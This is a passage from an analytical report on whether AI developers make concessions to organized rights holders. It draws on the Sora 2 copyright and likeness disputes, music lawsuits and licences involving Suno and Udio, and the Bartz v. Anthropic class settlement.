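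The last rival explanation is public visibility. Embarrassing coverage hurts a developer no matter who causes it, and a celebrity can attract it with one post. Organized groups also employ publicists, so some of their apparent bargaining power may come from press attention. A famous person winning a concession alone would support this explanation, while an obscure but well-organized group winning one without press coverage would count against it.

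### Sora 2 and the opt-out rule

All of these pressures affected OpenAI when it released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social media app, on 30 September 2025. The week before, the company had told film studios and talent agencies that the new version would generate copyrighted material unless the owners opted out, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out* (Babu, 2025). Recognizable public figures, however, would appear only with their permission.

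OpenAI also applied the permission rule to ordinary people. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), published on launch day, told users that "only you decide" who could use the digital character made from their face and voice. The usage policies quoted in OpenAI's *Sora 2*, the model's safety documentation, also prohibited using another person's likeness without permission. The hypothesis does not explain this well, because the rule covered millions of people with no agent or union. Legal entitlement may explain part of it, since California had passed a law the year before requiring performers' consent for digital replicas (MPR News, *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent*). OpenAI may also have feared a scandal over fake videos of real people.

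Copyright owners had a weaker rule and soon objected to it. Users made videos of SpongeBob SquarePants cooking drugs and Pikachu committing crimes. Studios and agencies could not request a blanket removal and had to object item by item, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI*. Disney refused to use the procedure and told OpenAI in a letter that copyright law did not require Disney to opt out. Warner Bros. Discovery complained about characters from *Rick and Morty*. The talent agency WME notified OpenAI that it was opting out all its clients at once, according to eWeek's *Hollywood Agencies and Studios Push Back on Sora 2*.

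OpenAI changed course on 3 October, three days after launching Sora 2. In *Sora update #1*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised copyright owners "more granular control" over their characters, including the power to forbid their use, and a share of the revenue from videos featuring them. Altman later said people had reacted differently once they saw the product, according to Creative Bloq's *Did OpenAI really not see the Sora 2 copyright controversy coming*.

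The Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade association, did not comment publicly until 6 October. In *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025), its chairman insisted that OpenAI, not copyright owners, was responsible for preventing infringement. The first change came before that statement, so the statement can't have caused it, although the studios may already have complained in private.

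The expected cost of refusing was high in any case. According to The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app* (2025), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley had warned that OpenAI was "opening themselves up to lawsuits" and pointed to the $1.5 billion that its competitor Anthropic had agreed to pay over pirated books. OpenAI also had future business to protect. Yves Bergquist, who directs an AI programme at the University of Southern California, told TheWrap that AI companies have a much bigger interest in good relations with media companies than in antagonizing them.

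Customer demand does not explain the episode well. Users enjoyed making videos of famous characters, and after the new restrictions some made videos to demand the characters back. In one, a fake Martin Luther King Jr. called for an end to the blocks. OpenAI kept the restrictions, so in this case the organized owners prevailed over the company's own users.

But the opt-out rule may have helped OpenAI even though it lasted only a few days. Sora quickly became the most popular free app in Apple's store, partly because of videos that OpenAI later blocked. A developer that doesn't know how likely a group is to act can launch first, gain users, and concede once complaints arrive. The entertainment lawyer Steven Stein told TheWrap that AI companies generally find it better to beg for forgiveness than to ask for permission.

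### Bryan Cranston, the King family and everyone else

The permission rule for likenesses didn't always work. During the invitation-only launch, users generated the face and voice of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. Cranston went to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose contracts bind film and television producers but not OpenAI. On 20 October the union, OpenAI, Cranston and three groups representing talent agents issued a joint statement.

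According to the version published by SAG-AFTRA (2025), OpenAI expressed regret, strengthened its safeguards and promised to respond "expeditiously" to complaints. The parties agreed that requiring permission had been OpenAI's policy "from the start". The union therefore obtained better enforcement of an existing rule, a smaller concession than the change from opt-out to opt-in promised to copyright owners.

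One family had already obtained something similar without a union. OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter Bernice King complained (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, 17 October 2025). The company maintained that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but said representatives of other figures could also ask for removal (MacRumors, *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns*, 2025). This is good evidence that visibility helps win concessions, although an estate at least has someone with the authority to decide for it.

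The consumer group Public Citizen had less success. On 10 November, its *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025) asked OpenAI to withdraw Sora, but OpenAI did not do so that autumn. J.B. Branch, who wrote the letter, was also concerned about harassment of women and about voters who could no longer trust what they saw. In *OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market*, Ortutay and O'Brien (2025) quote Branch as saying of OpenAI's earlier agreements, "That's all well and good if you're famous". OpenAI had spent the week before the letter responding to a Japanese trade association that represents Studio Ghibli and several video game makers.

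Public Citizen has staff, money and lawyers, so a lack of organization can't explain the difference. It had much less leverage than the Japanese association, because it owned no characters that OpenAI might want to license and could not promise that a deal would satisfy the public. It also asked OpenAI to withdraw the product, which costs a developer much more than filtering it.

The joint statement gave "all artists, performers, and individuals" the same right to determine whether and how Sora could simulate them, but a person must discover a video before using that right. SAG-AFTRA's national executive director, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told NPR that even rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a law review article, criticizes OpenAI for leaving individuals and estates to search the internet for misuse. Cranston had a union and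 agents to take up the matter, while someone whose classmate makes a humiliating video has only the app's report button and may never see the video.

By March 2026, private people were more exposed to imitation. At launch, the app did not let users upload photographs from a phone, which made it harder to imitate someone the model had never seen. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) announced that users could now animate pictures of family and friends after attesting that the people in them had consented. OpenAI applied especially strict content limits to these videos and continued to take measures to block public figures, but it relied on the uploader's word that private people had consented.

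The union also could have done little if OpenAI had dropped the policy. The joint statement includes no penalty, no right to inspect the safeguards and no minimum term for the policy. SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, said the protections should be "enshrined in law", and all the parties endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill against unauthorized digital replicas that was then before Congress.

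### How Sora ended

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026, one day after it described the new photo feature, that it would discontinue Sora. The app and website closed on 26 April, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* says the interface that let other companies' software use the model closes on 24 September. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and a shift towards business products. Demand had also fallen. Campaign Asia's *OpenAI shuts down Sora, billion-dollar Disney deal comes to an end* reports that downloads from Apple's American store dropped by 32 percent in December and a further 45 percent in January. Public Citizen got the withdrawal it had asked for, but there is little reason to count it as a concession.

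Even Disney, a very well-organized company with a licence to sell, could not make it worthwhile for OpenAI to keep Sora running. After refusing to opt out, Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters for use on Sora over three years and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. It was to receive stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, instead of a cash licence fee, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). When OpenAI discontinued Sora, the two companies wound down the partnership, and Disney said publicly that it respected OpenAI's decision.

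The studios had meanwhile repeated their success with another developer, the Chinese company ByteDance. On 12 February 2026 ByteDance launched a rival generator, Seedance 2.0, which also produced copyrighted characters. Eight days later the Motion Picture Association sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, the association's first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). ByteDance then added safeguards that took the association's feedback into account, according to the association's *Fostering Responsible Innovation*, though the association has an interest in reporting that its letter worked. Its members have strong copyright claims and world-famous characters as well as a trade association, so the effect of organization can't be separated from the effects of law, valuable content and fame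 in either dispute.

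## Music: record labels and independent artists with the same complaint

The disputes over AI music come closer to isolating the effect of organization, because record companies and independent musicians have sued the same two developers, Suno and Udio, over much the same conduct. Both developers admit that they took audio from YouTube to train their models and argue that this was fair use. Judge F. Dennis Saylor in Boston has ruled on both groups' suits against Suno, and Judge Alvin Hellerstein in New York has ruled on both groups' suits against Udio.

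### The labels' deals

A recorded song usually involves two copyrights. A record label often owns the recording copyright, and a publisher often controls the composition copyright. The major music companies have large catalogues of both.

Universal settled with Udio, the first settlement by any of the three major labels. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) describes licences for Universal's recordings and compositions, and a planned subscription service whose models train only on authorized music. Warner's two settlements followed about a week apart, according to Law360's *UMG Recordings, Inc. et al v. Uncharted Labs, Inc. et al*. Other rights holders then made their own agreements.

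| Date | Parties | What the rights holder obtained |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Universal and Udio | Payment for past copying, new licences, filtering of users' songs |
| November 2025 | Warner and Udio | A settlement and a licence |
| November 2025 | Warner and Suno | A settlement, a licence, an opt-in for artists, limits on downloads, retirement of Suno's old models |
| January and April 2026 | Merlin, then the publisher Kobalt, and Udio | Licensing deals |
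| June 2026 | National Music Publishers' Association and Udio | An industry-wide licence that values compositions and recordings equally in training |
| August 2026 | BMG and Suno | A licence, an opt-in for artists and songwriters, a settlement for past use |
| September 2026 | Believe and Suno | A global licence |
| September 2026 | Universal and ElevenLabs | A multi-year licence for a new service |

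Every rights holder in the table is a company or a standing body, as the hypothesis predicts. But a developer that feared nobody might have produced a similar list, simply to avoid thousands of separate negotiations. BMG's deal fits either explanation, because BMG never sued Suno, but by August 2026 Suno had seen what a lawsuit from a large music company involved.

The sums are mostly secret. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) reports that Suno's partners receive a share of its revenue and decide how much to pass on to artists. The article gets the dates of two deals wrong, so its account needs confirmation. Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) reports that the American Federation of Musicians has sued both companies over the settlement money.

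Suno released v6, its first models developed with these partners, on 9 September 2026 and retired the earlier ones, as it had promised Warner. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, said the company had trained v6 from scratch without any data from Universal or Sony, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). Suno used music from its partners and records of which of two generated songs users preferred.

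If Brody is right, Suno stopped training new models on Universal's and Sony's recordings even though neither company had a deal with it. Independent musicians whose work no partner handles would have benefited too, because the benefit was public in Esteban and Ray's sense. Universal and Sony dispute Brody's account. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports their allegation that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music.

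A day after the v6 release, Universal Music Group (2026) announced its licence to ElevenLabs, a company best known for synthetic voices. ElevenLabs will build a service on which fans can remix songs by participating artists, separate from the music generators it already sells. The announcement mentions no lawsuit between the companies. Angelo (2026) writes in *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform* that such licences turn AI music companies from lawsuit targets into paying customers. A label can therefore want a deal as much as the developer does.

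### The independents' suits

In *Class Action Complaint*, Justice (2025), a truck driver and country singer, told the court in New York that the labels' case had left independent artists "without a seat at the table". Justice proposed a class of independent musicians who hold U.S. copyright registrations for songs on streaming services. Requiring registration makes the claims easier to prove, but it excludes musicians who never registered anything, who are probably the least organized of all.

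Justice accuses Suno and Udio of copying songs for training, generating music that amounts to unauthorized adaptations of those songs, and stream ripping. Stream ripping means saving a copy of something a website only lets people play. YouTube uses a "rolling cipher" to hide the address of the underlying media file, and American law forbids circumventing a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Suno's lawyers answer that the cipher restricts copying, not access, because anyone can watch the videos for free.

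In May 2026 Judge Hellerstein let the independent musicians' circumvention claim against Udio proceed. He had already done the same for Sony and wrote, "I see no reason to deviate from my reasoning" (MLex, *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians*, 2026). He dismissed the adaptation claim but allowed Justice to rewrite it. A claim under Tennessee consumer law also failed, Bloomberg Law reported.

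Justice did better against Suno. On 20 August Saylor dismissed only the Tennessee claim, which Justice's lawyers said they had cited by mistake. Suno had objected that the musicians could not identify any generated song that copied one of theirs. The musicians had instead supplied about 100 examples that resembled other people's songs, and Saylor found it plausible that Suno's model had imitated theirs too. The musicians will still have to prove this with evidence from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records.

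Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* notes that, on circumvention, Saylor adopted the reasoning of a ruling made two days earlier in the labels' case. The independents had paid none of the labels' legal costs, so they were free riding in Olson's sense. Free riding has limits, because a favourable precedent can keep a musician's suit alive without bringing the musician any money.

The labels' licences may help other claimants in the same way. In October 2026 the music company Reservoir sued Suno over 1,050 compositions, including Joni Mitchell's "Both Sides Now". Reservoir argues that by signing deals with Warner, BMG and Believe, Suno all but admitted that a market for training licences exists, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026). The existence of such a market is relevant to market harm, one of the four fair use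 factors, and any musician can make the same argument.

Independent artists have had little trouble filing lawsuits. A group led by David Woulard, a Chicago firefighter and songwriter, filed proposed class actions against Suno and Udio in October 2025. Google released its music generator Lyria 3 on 18 February 2026, and sixteen days later the group sued Google, alleging that the company had used 44 million clips without permission. Google was the fourth developer the group had sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists’ Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026).

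At least one musician has sued alone. On 4 December 2026 Zachary Bishop, an electronic artist from Iowa who performs as Zanther, sued Udio over four songs. *Zanther sues Udio over AI song copies and stream ripping* (Boles, 2026) reports that Bishop typed "Song in the style of Zanther" and says about 30 seconds of the result substantially reproduces one of his choruses. He could recover at most $600,000 in statutory damages for infringement, or $150,000 per song, which is far more than four songs by a little-known artist are likely to have lost in sales. Statutory damages can therefore make it worthwhile for one person to sue without a group, though few musicians can show a court such a close match.

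Suno has made independents one offer outside any licence. *Suno Offers Cash As Formidable Lawyer Joins Artists' Lawsuit* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Suno offered them cash grants in June 2026, in the same week that Hagens Berman, a large class-action firm, joined Justice's lawyers. The timing may be a coincidence. A grant is a weaker concession than a licence because the company decides whether to offer another.

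Independents can also gain access to a licence through a distributor, a company that delivers their recordings to streaming services. Many musicians without a label pay TuneCore to do this. Believe owns TuneCore, so Suno's agreement with Believe may extend to some of them. As with Merlin's licence, musicians would gain access through an organization they had joined for another reason.

### Differences besides organization

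The labels' earlier filing explains less of the difference in outcomes than it did a year ago. Universal and Warner settled sixteen or seventeen months after they sued. Justice's suits had been pending that long by October and November 2026, apparently without a settlement.

But the labels' case had moved faster. Udio answered their complaint in less than six weeks. It responded to Justice's complaint by asking the court to dismiss the claims, and the ruling came eleven months after that complaint was filed. Eleven months into their case against Suno, the labels had already learned from the company that it downloaded audio from YouTube. The labels may have moved faster partly because they had better lawyers. They also gave Suno less to attack because, unlike Justice, they don't currently allege that its generated songs infringe their copyrights.

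The value of the music differs too, although v6 is some evidence that developers can do without the biggest catalogues. Suno says v6 is better than its predecessors, and if Brody is right, it contains nothing from Universal or Sony. No single independent artist is indispensable either, but Justice claims that independent artists own most of the music publicly available on streaming services. If so, they could jointly withhold more recordings than any label, but nobody has the authority to withhold them all.

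This makes it hard to treat catalogue value and organization as separate causes. The same problem applies to Merlin's members, who got a deal with Udio while Justice was still in court, because their recordings may also be more popular.

### Collecting societies

Songwriters in many countries belong to a collecting society, which licenses their compositions to broadcasters, venues and streaming services and divides the fees among them. The members are as scattered as independent recording artists, but the society has staff, lawyers and the authority to act for them. If being organized were enough, developers should have reached agreements with these societies early.

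GEMA, Germany's music collecting society, proposed a licence for generative AI before it went to court, according to AI Musicpreneur's *GEMA v. Suno*. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that GEMA sued Suno on 21 January 2025 and largely won on 31 July 2026. The Munich court ordered Suno to disclose its revenue and pay damages, but has not yet set the amount. STIM, GEMA's Swedish counterpart, introduced a licence for AI training in September 2025.

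The case concerned six compositions. The court found that Suno had infringed copyright by copying them for training in the United States and storing them in its model, which the judges compared to a compressed music file. It also found against Suno for offering the model in Germany and for the songs the model produced. GEMA says in *Court rules in favour of music creators* that the ruling requires AI services to pay for a licence.

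Being a collecting society directly helped GEMA get this result. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the court needed jurisdiction over copying that took place in America, and found that German law on collecting societies gave GEMA the right to a judgment in Germany. An individual songwriter could not have relied on that rule. GEMA could also choose well-known works from its members' repertoire, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". Models generally memorize material that appears many times in their training data, so an obscure songwriter would have had more trouble showing that Suno's model contained a particular song.

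Even so, Suno fought GEMA to judgment rather than make a concession, and it may appeal. GEMA's similar victory over OpenAI in November 2025 is under appeal, and a higher court could undermine the reasoning. The Danish collecting society, Koda, sued Suno in November 2025, and its Canadian counterpart, SOCAN, did so in September 2026. Britain's PRS for Music had joined the Danish case by 7 December, according to a headline published alongside Boles's report.

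### Organized claimants without a deal

Suno is a difficult case for the hypothesis that AI developers defer to organized stakeholders. It has licensed music from Warner, BMG and Believe, but it is in litigation with Universal, Sony, Reservoir, the publisher Round Hill and at least three collecting societies. These claimants are all permanent organizations, and a German court has already upheld one of their claims.

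Universal and Sony's 2024 complaint against Suno named 560 recordings as examples, because the company would not disclose what it had trained on. After gaining access to the training data, the labels identified another 61,026 with an audio-fingerprinting service. In August 2026, Judge Saylor refused to add these to the case, saying that they would cause complexity and delay, but suggested a separate suit, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. The labels filed one over 60,202 recordings on 18 September, as PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) describes.

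| | 560 recordings | 60,202 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum ordinary statutory damages ($750 each) | $420,000 | $45 million |
| Maximum for wilful infringement ($150,000 each) | $84 million | $9 billion |

Suno raised more than $400 million in June 2026, at a valuation of $5.4 billion. That money could cover the maximum damages in the original case, but the maximum in the newer suit, $9 billion, exceeds the company's valuation. Suno would owe nothing on these copyright claims if the courts accept its fair use defence, and a judge would be unlikely to award the full $9 billion even if they reject it. Still, few independent artists could search a developer's training data for tens of thousands of matches.

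A lawsuit can continue because the developer has refused to make an acceptable offer or because the claimant has refused to take one. The second explanation seems to fit Sony better. Its chairman, Rob Stringer, has said that licensing before a product launches is the only appropriate approach, and that Sony has engaged with more than 800 companies on subjects including ethical product creation. Round Hill, which is seeking damages it says could exceed $1 billion, has said outright that it doesn't intend to settle.

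Universal is equally organized in all its disputes, so organization can't explain why it has licensed Udio and ElevenLabs but is still suing Suno. One possible reason is that Universal wants what it calls a "licensed and protected" environment. Udio agreed to filter what users made, while Suno still lets paying subscribers download songs and release them elsewhere.

Another explanation is that Suno can better afford to fight. It reported $300 million in annual recurring revenue in February 2026, while Justice's complaint put Udio's funding at $10 million in mid-2025. Udio has since made deals with nearly everyone who could offer it a large catalogue. Suno accuses Universal and Sony of anticompetitive conduct, and Reservoir alleges that Suno always planned to infringe first and "settle on the cheap later". The rejected offers aren't public, so nobody outside the negotiations can say how far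 apart the two sides are on price.

The labels and Suno probably won't get a ruling on fair use until at least the second half of 2027. Saylor has set a deadline of 22 June 2027 for motions that could decide their original case without a trial, according to PayAuthors. Sony is also still suing Udio, and filed a second suit in July 2026 after Hellerstein refused to expand the original one (Moon, 2026, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*).

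In the original Udio case, the two sides have hired a statistician to help them agree on a representative sample of users' prompts and the resulting songs. Udio must hand over the sample by 18 December 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026). The parties had already obtained ten other extensions. Sony can afford the delay in the hope of a favourable precedent, and if it gets one, Justice and Bishop can cite it too.

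## Pooling small claims: authors, publishers and collective licences

Tony Justice is still waiting for a judge to certify a class of independent musicians, but book authors have already obtained a settlement. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the company that makes the Claude models agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest settlement in American copyright history. A federal court let three authors and two law firms act for the owners of nearly half a million books. The Authors Guild couldn't have settled its members' claims because it doesn't own their copyrights.

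### One company, two claims

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how Anthropic built its library. In early 2021, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded 196,640 pirated books from a collection called Books3, and that June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis. In July 2022, the company took another two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic could have bought books, but it wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog".

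In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to find books in other ways. Turvey emailed major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. Anthropic then bought millions of print books, many of them used, and had contractors strip off the bindings and scan the pages.

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use because it was highly transformative, meaning that the copying served a new purpose. He also ruled that scanning books the company had bought was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not.

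The authors therefore used the same lawyers to bring two claims against the same company, and only the piracy claim led to a payment. Alsup later refused to certify a class for the scanned books, largely because his earlier ruling had left class members so little to recover. This is good evidence that payment depends on legal entitlement, the main alternative explanation to organization. The next stage of the case is better evidence that organization matters.

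### What certification did to Anthropic's risk

Anthropic had pirated six books by the three authors. At the statutory maximum of $150,000 per book, it could have owed them $900,000, less than a day's revenue at a time when it was earning over $1 billion a year.

On 17 July 2025 Alsup certified a class of people and companies with rights in books from LibGen and PiLiMi. Their lawyers eventually listed 482,460 works.

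| | The three authors' six books | The 482,460 listed works |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum ordinary statutory damages ($750 each) | $4,500 | $362 million |
| Maximum for wilful infringement ($150,000 each) | $900,000 | $72 billion |

Anthropic's conduct was the same in both columns. The two sides had agreed on terms by the end of August, before a trial on the piracy claim that was due to start on 1 December. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* calls this "bet-the-company" litigation, the kind a defendant settles because losing could cost more than the company is worth.

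Certification also made a deal more useful to Anthropic. If it had paid only Bartz, Graeber and Johnson, everyone else could still have sued. The class settlement bound every member who didn't opt out, and the court received 350 valid opt-out requests, covering 1,802 works, or less than 0.4 percent of the list. For these books, both p (the chance that the group acts) and b (the share of the threat that a deal removes) in the earlier inequality rose close to 1.

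The authors' position was still risky. Anthropic's request for an appeals court to review the certification was pending when the parties settled. White & Case's *The sleeping bear of AI litigation is starting to wake up* (2025) notes that American courts have historically been sceptical of class actions over intellectual property. The settlement came to about four times the statutory minimum and 2 percent of the maximum, roughly what one would expect if both sides had a lot to fear.

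### Why one author would rarely sue

Anthropic's lawyers argued that the authors didn't need a class because statutory damages are "designed to give litigation value to each individual case", according to Daily Journal's *Judge certifies class against Anthropic for copyright infringement*. Judge Alsup disagreed, writing in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) that without a class action "there will likely be no action at all".

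The lawyers' bills support Alsup. *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) puts their past and expected work at 34,382 hours, worth $27.1 million at their normal rates, or an average of $788 an hour. The most common award in copyright cases, $750 per work, wouldn't pay for one of those hours, and the $150,000 maximum would pay for about 190. A suit over one book would take much less work than a class action, but the author would still have to fight a large company over fair use. A court can order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees, but someone has to fund the case until then and bear the loss if it fails.

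Statutory damages solve part of this problem. Without them, an author might be able to prove only one lost sale, worth perhaps $15. Statutory damages raise the value of the claim to hundreds or thousands of dollars, and a class action then combines enough claims to interest a law firm.

The lawyers' time and $2.6 million in expenses came to about $29.7 million, or 2 percent of the $1.5 billion settlement. By Olson's condition, an owner paying for the whole case alone would therefore have needed about 2 percent of the listed works, or 9,600 books, to come out ahead, even if certain to win.

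No author has written that many, but some publishers have the rights to more. Wolters Kluwer's search of the list returned about 12,000 works for Elsevier, 19,500 for HarperCollins and 20,000 for Wiley. Publishers must share many of the payments with authors, so their real threshold was higher, and it would double again if they had only an even chance of winning. Still, a big publisher could have sued over its own books for less than the cost of a class action. No publisher was among the plaintiffs, and publishers entered the case only because Alsup defined the class to include them. So a large stake and a capable legal department weren't enough to make a company act first. Perhaps the publishers expected to do better by selling licences.

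Two law firms, Lieff Cabraser and Susman Godfrey, took the risk instead, covering the expenses and working unpaid in the hope of a share of the proceeds. That makes them entrepreneurs in Wilson's sense. They first asked for 20 percent of the fund, then 12.5 percent. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, awarded them $101.6 million, or 6.8 percent, because she thought more would be a windfall.

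This left authors about $195 more for each claimed work than the firms' second request would have. But smaller fees also make lawyers less willing to take cases they are likely to lose for future groups. The award was 3.75 times the firms' normal rates, so a firm that is paid only when it wins breaks even on its time if it wins slightly more than one such case in four. At 12.5 percent, the multiple would have been 6.92, and winning about one in seven would have been enough.

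### From seven million copies to 440,490 claims

The plaintiffs' lawyers built the list from the files Anthropic handed over, according to Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Search Tips for Works List Lookup*. Most files didn't lead to a payment. The two middle figures below are approximate and come from The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Portal Goes Live*, which summarizes the settlement's official FAQ.

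| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Copies from LibGen and PiLiMi | About 7 million |
| Left after removing duplicates | About 4 million |
| Of these, works in English | About 1.5 million |
| Works on the final list | 482,460 |
| Works claimed by 16 April 2026 | 440,490 |

Duplicates account for the largest drop, and nobody lost a payment when they were removed, because the law allows one award per work no matter how many copies a defendant makes. Writer Beware's *Has the Anthropic Settlement Changed Everything?* calculates that authors and publishers claimed about 7 percent of the pirated works, but its total includes the duplicates. Without them, the share is closer to 11 percent.

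Most of the 2.5 million works in other languages were excluded because nobody had registered them in the United States. Language was not itself a ground for exclusion, and many English-language books were excluded for the same reason or because their owners had registered them too late. Others had neither an ISBN, the standard number that identifies an edition of a book, nor an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent.

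Each condition made the books easier to handle together:

- **Registration before the download, or within three months of publication:** this entitles the owner to statutory damages, so nobody has to calculate the loss for each book.
- **Registration within five years of publication:** the law then presumes that the certificate is correct, so nobody has to prove afresh who wrote each book and who owns it.
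- **An ISBN or ASIN:** this lets the lawyers match a file to its registration by computer.

Class certification depended heavily on good records. Some files in the Books3 collection had names like "math", and Alsup refused to certify a class for its books because the plaintiffs had no reliable way to identify so many of them. The owners of those books had much the same complaint as the owners of books in LibGen, but LibGen had a better catalogue.

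Owners claimed 91.3 percent of the listed works. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* cites estimates that average participation in class actions is below 10 percent. Existing organizations probably account for much of the difference. The Authors Guild, the Science Fiction Writers of America and more than 170 publishers supplied contact details for the people the court needed to reach. Even so, Wolters Kluwer reports that by late 2025 the settlement's administrator had found contact information for 97 percent of the publishers but only 66 percent of the authors. The 91.3 percent is also a share of works, not people, and a work counts as claimed even if only its publisher files.

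The payment per work is easy to misread, because two different calculations give almost the same answer. Alsup divided the whole $1.5 billion by the 482,460 listed works and got about $3,100 before any deductions, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup issues opinion on preliminary approval of class action settlement* (2025) reports. To find what claimants will receive, one has to subtract the costs and divide by the claimed works:

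($1,500 million − $122.5 million) / 440,490 ≈ $3,127.

The $122.5 million covers legal fees, expenses, administration and $15,000 for each of the three class representatives. By the hearing in May 2026, the number of claimed works had risen to 447,576, which would reduce the payment to about $3,078 per work before interest. An author who still has a publisher shares this sum with it. The first payments were due in the week of 23 November 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. Anthropic has until September 2027 to pay the last of its four instalments.

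### The authors without a registration

Many objectors asked the court to widen the class or add books to the list. Martínez-Olguín held that people without a book on the list were outside the class and so had no standing to object to the settlement. She added that they had lost nothing, because the settlement leaves their claims "preserved and unaffected".

She repeated Alsup's reasons for the registration rule: timely registration lets every class member seek statutory damages and rely on the certificate as evidence. The class lawyers had also argued in their *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) that the rule doesn't exclude independent or foreign authors, because anyone can register a book. The judge left that argument out of her order.

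The preserved claims are probably worth very little. An American author must register a book before suing over it, and registering now is too late to qualify for statutory damages. The author would have to sue alone and prove an actual loss, against a company that has already settled with the people who had the strongest claims. The three-year time limit for copyright suits may also have run out. The court's answer is legally sound, but it puts these authors back in the position that Alsup thought would produce no lawsuits.

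Some of the excluded owners were well organized. Eight Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, joined the objections to the scope of the class. They have managers and lawyers, so they must have been able to act. Other authors lost out because their publishers failed to register their books. The Authors Guild says Macmillan has offered to compensate its affected authors, and the Guild hopes other publishers will do the same. One class member has appealed, partly over the unregistered books.

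Writer Beware reports that about a hundred authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement have sued Anthropic themselves. Their suits give some support to Anthropic's claim that statutory damages make smaller cases worthwhile. But these plaintiffs also acted together, and they sued after the class lawyers had established what Anthropic downloaded.

Once Anthropic has paid, the class will have no further role. Some objectors wanted a licensing scheme or credit for authors in Claude's answers, but Martínez-Olguín replied that these went beyond the settlement. The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but gives authors no say over future training. Authors keep the right to sue over anything Anthropic did after 25 August 2025 and over what its models produce. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) presents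 this right as an advantage, which it is for authors who can find another lawyer.

### Licences for large news publishers

Unlike the settlement, a licence can provide continuing income and some control over future use. News publishers have mostly negotiated licences individually. The Associated Press signed with OpenAI in July 2023, Axel Springer in December 2023, the Financial Times in April 2024 and News Corp in May 2024. *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported that the News Corp deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, including credits for OpenAI's services. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 but licensed its journalism to Amazon in 2025, for $20 million to $25 million a year, according to the *Journal*.

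Small publishers have seldom had offers like these. In July 2023 OpenAI promised $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which funds local newsrooms, and up to $5 million more in credits. This was a grant, like the money Suno later offered independent musicians, and not payment for the use of newsrooms' articles. The AI search company Perplexity shares revenue with publishers through a programme, and in August 2025 it announced a $42.5 million pool for them. Many publishers would share that pool, which is smaller than News Corp's reported yearly average.

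Litigation has been harder for small publishers too. Registering copyright is a particular burden for a website that publishes all day, and the Copyright Office only introduced a simpler procedure for news sites in July 2024. Two news sites, Raw Story and AlterNet, sued OpenAI in 2024 for removing copyright information from their articles, a claim that doesn't require registration. A judge in New York dismissed the case that November because the sites hadn't shown a concrete injury.

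A small publisher has someone who can sign a contract, so it isn't diffuse in the way a chatbot's users are. But small publishers are diffuse as a group, because nobody can withhold all their work at once. News Corp also has much more to sell than a local paper, including large archives behind paywalls, so its deals would be unsurprising even if organization made no difference.

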